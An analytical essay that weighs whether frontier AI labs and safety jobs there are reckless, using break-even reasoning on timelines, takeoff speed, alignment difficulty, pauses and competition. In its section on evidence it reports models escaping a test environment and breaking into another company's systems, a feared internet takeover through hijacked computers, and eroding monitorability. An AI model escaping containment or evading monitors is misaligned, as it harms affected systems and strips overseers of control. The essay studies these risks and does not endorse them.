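*Contra double crux* (Lewis 2017) argues that on most hard subjects, reasonable people hold their views because of many considerations, none of them decisive, so a single crux is rare and one that both opponents share is rarer still. Lewis's example is a disagreement with a friend, on which they had bet money, about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost the bet, but he saw no reason why losing should change his friend's mind as much, since the friend's good opinion might rest on other evidence.

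In the discussion that followed, Lewis proposed a way to catch false cruxes. Let *B* be the conclusion and *C* the supposed crux. If *B* cannot be true unless *C* is, then every possible situation in which *B* is true is also one in which *C* is true, so

P(*B*) ≤ P(*C*).

Nobody should be more confident of a conclusion than of its weakest crux. If someone is 90% sure that a lab does net harm, but only 60% sure of the belief they call their crux, either they are overconfident or they have other reasons that would support much of their conclusion even without the crux. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one in the other side's favour, that people trained in the method would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

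The rule is a little too strict for everyday cruxes, because changing one's mind rarely means dropping to zero. Suppose that losing the crux would bring the person's confidence down to 50%, the highest it could be if they no longer leaned towards the conclusion. Even if they were certain of the conclusion whenever the crux held, their overall confidence could then be at most

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

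So 80% would be consistent with a 60% crux, but 90% still would not. The check requires only two numbers from each person.

Lewis recommends a method he has seen very good philosophers use. Each person offers the considerations that most influence their view. They rank these by how much they disagree about each one and how easily discussion might shift it, then discuss them in order, moving on when a topic stops being productive. Neither person has to find a consideration that would settle the dispute, and the two need not be influenced by the same ones.

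Among several replies from defenders of double crux, one CFAR instructor answered that most people's beliefs depend on fewer reasons than they appear to. He or she argued that people collect extra justifications after making up their minds, because twenty reasons impress others more than one does, and that many of these don't affect the belief. Lewis concluded that if careful thinkers seldom have a single crux, a person who finds one should worry that they have given one consideration too much weight, and should check whether people who know the subject also think it decisive. That seems good advice for anyone whose view of a lab depends entirely on one forecast.

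Another instructor said that many reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. A person may have dozens of grounds for believing that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but none of them matter if the person turns out to be standing on the moon. Similarly, an engineer might give ten reasons why her safety research is valuable, all of which assume that there will be time to use the results. If dangerous AI arrives next year, all ten fail. Lewis's objection is strongest when a person's reasons are independent of one another, and people do not always know whether theirs are.

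A third reply was that the search still helps when no single belief is decisive. A person with twelve reasons can pick the one that would shift their confidence most and start there. Lewis agreed that this was sensible but said it was no longer double crux. This approach is close to the one he recommended. Later researchers have tried to score such beliefs formally.

In CFAR's workshop classes on double crux, participants paired off, chose a topic they disagreed about and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help. Of 124 people, 49% reported finding a double crux. On average they rated the value of their conversation at 8.1 out of 10, but those who had not found one still gave theirs 7.6. These are self-reports by people who had chosen to attend, and nobody checked afterwards whether the cruxes would have changed their minds.

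A much lower estimate appears in the comments under Sabien's chapter. A defender of the method, who described CFAR's experience with it, guessed that a belief has one dominant crux about a third of the time. A critic replied that if the two people's chances are independent, both will have a crux about one time in nine, and because those cruxes must also match, a double crux should turn up perhaps one time in twenty. The defender agreed that about 5% sounded right. The workshop pairs may have done better because they could choose suitable topics. They may also have persuaded themselves that they had succeeded. The critic suggested that a keen pupil and a respected teacher could invent a crux without noticing. The defender found this plausible but had tried to allow for it in their own estimate.

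In 2017 a CFAR instructor told Lewis that he would lean towards giving up on double crux if people could find one in only 10% to 25% of disagreements. By that standard, 5% is a failure. According to the defender, CFAR came to care less about the formal procedure and more about what it called the spirit of double crux: looking for your own cruxes, preferring concrete claims that evidence could disprove, assuming that the other person has reasons, and hiding less of your thinking. Lewis had attributed the success of the conversations to these habits from the beginning.

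People may still learn the habits better by practising the procedure. CFAR once split a workshop in two and taught double crux to one half, while the other half discussed how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. The first group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But only that group had been told to turn disagreements into specific predictions or observations, which is the second step of the procedure, and that instruction alone might explain the difference. The comparison was informal, and it supports the second step more than the search for a shared crux.

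Lewis is probably right that double cruxes are rare in disputes as complicated as those about AI labs, but the exchange between Arnold and Greenblatt suggests that looking for one can still be worthwhile. Arnold's proposed crux failed within one reply. As a result, Greenblatt had to explain what his strategy did depend on, and Arnold had to find the missing steps in his own argument.

### When neither person knows enough

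One reader of Sabien's chapter had a different complaint, based on discussions with several people who practised the method. They had argued about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. It would have made sense to read about surgery or at least watch a video, but they searched for testable beliefs among the things they already thought they knew. The reader blamed the chapter, which says a lot about examining one's own beliefs and mentions research and experiments only briefly.

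Two equally ignorant people can follow all five steps correctly and still agree on an if-then statement that any specialist would reject. They may also never think of the consideration a specialist would raise first. Lewis guesses that, surprisingly often, reading a book improves a person's beliefs faster than talking to an opponent does. When he finds he does not know about an important consideration, he often prefers to stop the discussion and read.

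The method works best when people check the evidence early. A CFAR instructor described a conversation about whether a country should open its borders, in which one person was astonished to learn that the other expected almost no increase in immigration. How much immigration would rise turned out to be a double crux, and they resolved it with published statistics and a rough calculation. People arguing about a lab could look up which of its safety results have appeared in its products, or ask someone who has worked there, before spending an hour on what they would conclude from each answer.

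Some cruxes in this dispute have no answer that anyone can look up. Greenblatt's estimate that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 40% to 20% was, as he said, a guess. But he and Arnold had both spent years on the subject, and their guesses drew on a lot of reading and argument. Two newcomers who reached the same question would do better to collect several such estimates, with the reasons behind them, than to make up their own from scratch.

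## How timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty change the verdict

Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty affect the verdict by changing the values in the break-even inequality, especially *c*, the risk each lost month adds, and *s*, the risk a piece of safety work could remove.

### Timelines

Someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a reason to judge any speed-up more harshly, because each month is a larger share of the time left. Suppose, for illustration, that every halving of the remaining time adds five points of risk. The lab in the earlier example removed 0.3 points through its safety work but shortened the remaining time by 0.6 months (60% of a one-month speed-up). Losing 0.6 months adds 0.37 points if dangerous AI is a year away, so the lab does net harm, but only 0.04 points if it is ten years away, so the lab does net good.

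This result depends on treating the speed-up as a fixed number of months. A lab might instead speed up the whole field enough to cut the remaining time by 5%. That would remove 0.6 months from one year or six months from ten, and on the same assumption either reduction adds 0.37 points. The lab would do net harm in both cases, so timelines would not be a crux. People arguing about dates should therefore check that they mean the same kind of speed-up.

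Short timelines also reduce the value of slow safety work. If the university post the engineer was considering would involve five years of theory, it would finish too late to make an AI that arrives in two any safer. A lab team that studies current models might produce something useful in months. So someone who expects dangerous AI within two years can, without contradiction, call a company's next training run reckless and advise her to join its safety team. A critic with the same timelines might answer that she should campaign for a pause instead, since campaigning doesn't require a frontier model and could also have an effect quickly.

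Extra time may be more valuable at some stages of AI development than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, and that extra time is therefore valuable now.

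If he is right, the world lost little when a company sped up progress by a month in 2023, but would lose much more from the same speed-up now, because a month of preparation has become very useful. This view is convenient for someone whose company was already training large models in 2023, but it also commits him to judging speed-ups today more harshly. Its weakness is that some preparation depends more on having enough time than on having more advanced models. Governments take years to write laws and negotiate treaties, so a month lost in 2023 also left less time for that work.

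### Takeoff speed

Many safety researchers plan to correct each model's faults and apply what they learn to the next. Takeoff speed determines how long they have to do this.

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how a fast takeoff might go. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) AI first helps a company make two years' worth of progress in one year. The better models then help it make another two years' worth in six months, the same again in three months, and again in six weeks. Together, the four steps fit eight years of progress at the old pace into less than two years. By the last step, researchers have six weeks to find and correct faults before a jump that would once have taken two years.

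The most serious problems might also appear late. Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), suggested that many of them might arise only in systems near human level. Researchers could study such systems for years in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would first meet these problems when they had the least time to solve them. Someone who defends a lab because it learns from each model should therefore think worse of the lab if they become convinced that takeoff will be fast, unless the lab also plans to slow down.

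A fast takeoff also makes any lead more important. If two years of progress takes six weeks, a company three months ahead of its rivals has a lead equal to about four years of progress at the old pace. Someone who trusts that company may want it to stay in front, while someone who distrusts it will see a much greater danger that it dominates everyone else. But the company could still pause for only three months to make its models safe before its rivals caught up. How much safety work it could do in that time would depend on how far AI speeds up safety research too.

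Some delays slow such a process more than others. Lifland and his colleagues modelled a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. They estimate that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, because the rule would apply again to each new model. They estimate that delaying a single training run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Still, a critic who expects a fast takeoff has good reason to ask what a lab does between models before giving it credit for a late launch.

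### Alignment difficulty

Extra safety work has the most effect when success at alignment is possible but not assured. It achieves little if alignment is easy, because developers would succeed without it, or if alignment is practically impossible. Working at a lab therefore does not necessarily become more reckless as alignment gets harder.

Anthropic set out a version of this idea in March 2023. In its optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. A catastrophe caused by these methods failing is very unlikely, so the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. Anthropic accepted that its alignment work would then matter much less and might also bring useful AI sooner.

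In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was plausible but enough scientific and engineering work could prevent it. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference here. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody could control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world to stop. In a slightly less pessimistic case, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

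Anthropic proposed research useful in all three scenarios because it did not know which was true. A company can divide its research among scenarios, but it must either train a frontier model or not. Anthropic also warned that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed, and that signs of it could be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore said it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise. In a fast takeoff, signs of the worst scenario might appear only weeks before it was too late to act.

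Amodei now defends building frontier models by arguing that people can make the risk very small by making the right choices. He also wrote, in a passage Lifland quotes, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland expects that making AI safe will require many years of slowdown, even with help from AI, and he points out that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants an international agreement as well as an early pause. If negotiations failed and China insisted on racing, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

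*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also identifies alignment difficulty as the basis of Amodei's case. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's strategy is justified only if good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which he doubts. He and Amodei agree that the strategy depends on this condition but disagree about whether it holds.

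Alignment difficulty affects how much harm a speed-up does, as well as how much safety work is worth. Losing a month matters most when that month could have changed the outcome. If alignment is impossible but governments might agree to stop, speeding up AI is very harmful because it gives them less time to agree. If nobody will stop, the same speed-up barely changes the probability of catastrophe. A complete pessimist could therefore estimate a very low *c*, and would need a different standard, such as consent, to explain why the work is reckless.

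### Likely to go wrong, or hard to fix?

People who say that alignment is hard may mean that AI will probably develop goals its makers did not intend, or that its makers will struggle to notice and correct such goals. These two beliefs can support different verdicts even when they lead to the same estimate of risk.

Suppose one person thinks a very capable model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that developers would fail to correct it in 20% of those cases. Another thinks the chance of misalignment is only 10%, but that nobody could ever correct it. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Research that halved the rate of failed corrections would lower the first person's estimate to 5% but leave the second's unchanged. The first person therefore has a strong reason to support safety teams at labs, while the second thinks the risk can be reduced only by preventing misalignment or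 stopping the model from being built.

Arnold and Greenblatt's exchange involved both beliefs. Evidence that models often misbehave would be relevant to Greenblatt's question of how much misalignment should worry Anthropic's leaders, but it would not settle Arnold's question of how long a solution might take.

### Which combinations support which verdict

The table combines these beliefs, using expected harm as the standard for recklessness. "Short and fast" means short timelines and a fast takeoff.

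| Alignment | Timelines and takeoff | Building the next frontier model | Taking a safety job at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Any | Not reckless on account of misalignment, though misuse could make it so | Achieves little |
| Moderately hard | Long and slow | Acceptable if the lab's safety gains exceed the harm from its speed-up | Useful, but so is slower work elsewhere |
| Moderately hard | Short and fast | Reckless unless the lab slows down enough to check each model | Most useful |
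| Very hard | Long and slow | Reckless, because it uses up time in which governments could agree to stop | Useful mainly for gathering evidence of danger |
| Very hard | Short and fast | Reckless | Useful only if the evidence persuades others to stop in time |

The third row shows how one set of forecasts can support a harsh verdict on a company and a favourable one on a job there. Timelines can also be long and takeoff fast, which gives slow research outside the labs time to succeed but leaves developers little time during the takeoff to correct anything it missed.

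### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

The best public evidence on takeoff speed comes from METR, an outside research organisation. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes these conclusions, also reports that Anthropic's combined benchmark score was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

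METR attributed most of the present acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess was about 80%. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next year. But its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, so it was not confident about this.

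METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic was therefore judging how much a safety report could help competitors advance their capabilities, and people outside the company have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

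The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public test scores differently. One model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord found progress only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had not relied mainly on the public scores. METR also reported that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. Ord's objection is reasonable for anyone who can see only the public data, but even a 1.4-fold speed-up would be substantial.

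In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, tries to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. She reasons that if only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, for example, they must now improve three times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times.

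Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not directly give them more of it. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she considers this very uncertain. Staff there informally report a roughly twelvefold increase.

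If better models keep raising that productivity, takeoff could be very fast. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

These changes in forecasts do not all lead to the same policy. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration, and sees the report as another reason for companies to stop or for others to stop them. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he treated the study as an argument for giving outside evaluators more access. Amodei, who called for a slowdown while METR was still working on its study, wants companies to coordinate on the pace of progress without halting it. A safety researcher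 who expects to have only a year or two might conclude that this is the worst time to leave a frontier lab.

The report leaves open whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. METR measured well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with answers that are easy to check. If AI speeds up both equally, researchers may still complete the same amount of safety work before each new level of capability. If safety research depends more on judgement that is hard to grade, capabilities could advance much faster than safety. So even if capabilities progress doubles, we can't tell whether safety is falling behind without also measuring the speed of safety research.

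The study also bears on Anthropic's promise to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic reported that its acceleration was below that threshold, but according to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it has crossed it, citing its present rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Defenders can point out that the company let outsiders check its claim, but critics can reply that the claim wasn't reliable enough to accept without that check.

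### Why one finding can make both sides more confident

Recent evidence about how models behave has had a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of models that is more capable but no worse aligned could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He concludes that companies should slow down and use the time to study and correct such behaviour. Someone who already thinks alignment is intractable can take the same incident as proof that companies should stop.

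Both reactions can be reasonable. Suppose a lab's work lowers risk by one point if alignment is moderately hard, raises risk by one point if alignment is very hard, and has no effect if alignment is easy. A defender and a critic of the lab both think there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy. The defender gives 50% to moderately hard and 20% to very hard, and the critic swaps the last two figures. Both then learn of misbehaviour that is three times as likely if alignment is moderately or very hard as if it is easy.

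| | Easy | Moderately hard | Very hard | Expected points of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, before | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Defender, after | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 0.375 |
| Critic, before | 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.30 |
| Critic, after | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | −0.375 |

Both were right to infer from the finding that alignment is probably not easy. But they disagreed about whether it is moderately hard or very hard, and the finding was equally likely in either case, so it made each of them more confident in their original verdict.

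Still, not every result can support both sides. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that during one of Anthropic's security tests, a model detected that it was on the open internet, contrary to its instructions, and stopped. The security specialist Katie Moussouris called this an example of alignment. A critic can answer that good behaviour today is weak evidence about much stronger systems, as Anthropic warned in 2023. But anyone who becomes more pessimistic when a model misbehaves must become at least slightly more optimistic when it has the same opportunity and behaves well. Otherwise no behaviour could count against their view. A defender makes the same mistake by taking every fault as proof that testing works and every clean result as proof that the model is safe.

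Evidence about monitoring may do more to separate the two sides, because it bears on whether people can catch and correct misbehaviour. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. Defenders can argue that this calls for more monitoring research on frontier models, while critics can argue that developers are losing a safeguard their plans depend on.

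The institute had warned in May that oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened effectively. We should therefore expect some decline whether the problem is moderately hard or nearly impossible. A better test is whether developers can reverse the decline when they seriously try. The critic should become less pessimistic if developers can restore monitoring and the same methods keep working on the next few generations of models. If each repair fails on the next model, the defender should start to doubt that more safety work at the frontier will be enough.

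## Whether one lab's choices change the outcome

Someone can accept that a lab's next model is dangerous and still doubt that stopping it would help, because another company might soon build something similar. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 when it dropped a commitment, made in earlier versions of its safety policy, to pause if dangerous capabilities arrived before adequate safeguards (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's new reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

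Critics reply that a careful lab is also a competitor its rivals are afraid of losing to, so Anthropic and OpenAI can each give the other a reason to hurry. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that holds back gives the others time to win its customers, investors and best researchers, so none of them wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

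The two sides disagree about *r*, which in the break-even inequality is the share of a speed-up that would not happen without the lab. Nobody can observe *r* directly. It is easier to estimate how far behind the next lab is, or where a lab's chips and staff would go if it closed.

### How far behind the next lab is

Suppose the leading lab is *L* months ahead of the next one and stops all its work for *D* months. If the second lab carries on at the same speed, the world reaches the leader's next level of capability when either of them gets there, whichever is sooner. The stop therefore delays that level by

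min(*D*, *L*).

If the leading lab is three months ahead, pausing for six weeks delays worldwide progress by six weeks, but stopping for a year or permanently delays it by only three months. If the second-place lab stops, it delays nothing unless the leader then feels able to slow down. So the claim that others will take a lab's place is a much stronger argument against closing the lab than against a short pause by the leading lab. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new policy as committing the company to hold back for safety only when it is in the lead.

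People in the industry think *L* is small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from frontier labs, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was about three months, and that the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. This was an informal show of hands, but Amodei also puts the leading American companies within a few months of one another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

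The two leading companies sometimes reach the same result at almost the same time. In October 2026, each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. If either company had not existed, the world would probably still have had the result within weeks. But this example is only suggestive, because people remember coincidences better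 than results that one lab reached alone, and labs that watch each other may choose the same problems. It also doesn't show how far behind the third lab is, which is what matters if both leaders stop.

The formula assumes that followers keep their speed when the leader stops, but Chinese companies probably wouldn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies' released models about seven months behind the American frontier. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American work, for instance by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If all American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that an American slowdown would use up part of the lead but probably not all. If only Anthropic stopped, though, Chinese labs could still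 learn from OpenAI.

The same evidence supports the critics in another way, because it shows that Anthropic has been speeding up some of the competitors it gives as a reason to keep going. Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had harvested about 16 million exchanges with its models. It has since started hiding its models' full reasoning, and says early evidence suggests that this cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%.

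### What the six-week delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this very substantial in a race where American rivals are so close (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

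The group's model treats AI progress as a loop in which computing power and research produce better AI systems, which do more of the research. The forecasters base it partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model estimates dates for milestones such as when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A policy's effect is the difference between the dates with and without it. In this case, Lifland assumed that Anthropic would stop pretraining but continue its other research.

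That assumption explains much of the result. Researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the January run, and they can improve existing models through later stages of training. OpenAI recently published a graph of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, therefore rate a limit on pretraining as useful but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down.

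Lifland suspects that two to three days is slightly too low, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI's graph also shows pretraining improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a company may now lose more by postponing it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei accepts that continuing smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. However, Amodei was writing about Anthropic's own delay, while Lifland was writing about when dangerous capabilities arrive.

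It would be a mistake to read the 5% to 7% as the share of Anthropic's work that rivals would not replace. Anthropic's own researchers make up much of the lost time, so the figure could be just as low if the company had no rivals at all. The ratio also changes greatly with the kind of work that stops. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study rules that make companies wait before using each new model for AI research. (ASI is superintelligence.)

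| What stops | Length | Modelled delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run (Lifland) | 42 days | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 5–7% |
| Research use of each new model (Gould and Bostock) | 14 days | 37 days, to superintelligence | 264% |
| Research use of each new model (Gould and Bostock) | 60 days | 126 days, to superintelligence | 210% |

The last two ratios exceed 100% because the wait applies again to every new model. To isolate how much of a lab's research rivals would replace, forecasters would have to compare the delay in dangerous capabilities if that lab stopped all its research with the delay if every lab did. If the delays were 10 days and 42 days, rivals would be replacing about three quarters of what the lab gave up.

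Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay may do Anthropic a lot of commercial harm while gaining the world very little time. If a month of extra time removes one point of risk, a gain of two to three days removes at most a tenth of a point. Most of the benefit would then have to come from what Anthropic does during the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others.

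### Where the chips, money and staff would go

Closing a lab would have different effects from delaying one training run. Only five companies have been able to afford the billions of dollars that a leading model costs, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and three of them have had disappointing results. The most important race is between OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right and Anthropic closed, no new company could quickly replace it, and OpenAI would lose the rival that most obviously forces it to hurry.

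But Anthropic's resources would still exist. AI companies are short of chips, so others would probably buy its computing power within months. Many of its customers would switch to OpenAI or Google, and investors might follow them. Its researchers' knowledge would be harder to transfer, because some would refuse to work for a competitor and a team that has broken up can't easily rebuild what it knew. The six-week delay offers almost no evidence on any of this, because Anthropic kept its staff and went on selling its products. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

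The same question applies to a single employee. If an engineer turns down a pretraining job, the lab hires its second choice. If that person would do 90% as much, the lab loses a tenth of the engineer's output. The second choice may well come from a rival lab, which then needs a replacement. If the engineer leaves the industry, eventually one of these jobs stays empty or goes to a newcomer, and the industry can lose much more than a tenth. The size of that loss depends on how many qualified people are waiting to enter the industry. High salaries and fast hiring suggest there are too few.

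An employee can also matter as an example. Anthropic lost only one researcher when Coxon resigned. But in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and hiring a replacement could not undo that.

### Whether rivals follow a lab's example

Amodei argues that Anthropic makes other companies safer through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance.

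Some of Anthropic's practices have spread. It published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year. In September 2026 it promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Mowshowitz says neither company has yet given evaluators all the access it promised. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's government has since recommended continuing independent evaluation of every major AI company. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation, and recent incidents of AI breaking into computer systems may have persuaded officials more than Anthropic did.

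Influence of this kind could easily matter more than the delay's direct effect. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days. If a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days, then raising the chance of such a law by two percentage points postpones it by about two and a half days on average, as much as the six-week delay achieves directly. This comparison is rough because the two estimates concern different milestones. The delay could also lower the chance of a law if legislators conclude that companies are already restraining themselves.

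The delay can influence rivals only if they believe it is real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for investors. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages as usual. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule really moved, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

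It is also unclear which lab is following the other. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI had already paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the autumn, after finding that its new model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI should surpass people came a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, probably too soon for the essay to have prompted it. OpenAI also published its perplexity figures, even though they help competitors gauge its progress. It might do such things without Anthropic, or it might do them because Anthropic is a rival that recruits people on the strength of its reputation for safety.

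### The world with and without Anthropic

Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. For the inequality to support him, Anthropic's safety work and example must be hard to replace (high *q*), and rivals must have been likely to produce most of its speed-up anyway (low *r*). These conditions are hard to meet together, because being at the front helps a lab influence both safety and speed. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

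RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, offered a simple defence of carrying on. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. The argument leaves out two things, the chance that Anthropic gets there first and the effect of its presence on everyone's speed. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it stays in the race, and let *g* be the number of points by which its absence would improve the odds by making the race slower. Staying is better if

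20*p* > *g*.

If *p* is one half, Anthropic should stay unless its absence would improve the odds by more than 10 points. If each extra month removes one point of risk, its absence would have to give the world more than ten extra months. Closing Anthropic today would probably give less than that if OpenAI is only three months behind. The answer might be different if nobody had founded Anthropic, since it has had about six years to attract investment and push competitors to move faster. Arnold's anger about the founding is therefore consistent with thinking Anthropic should not close now.

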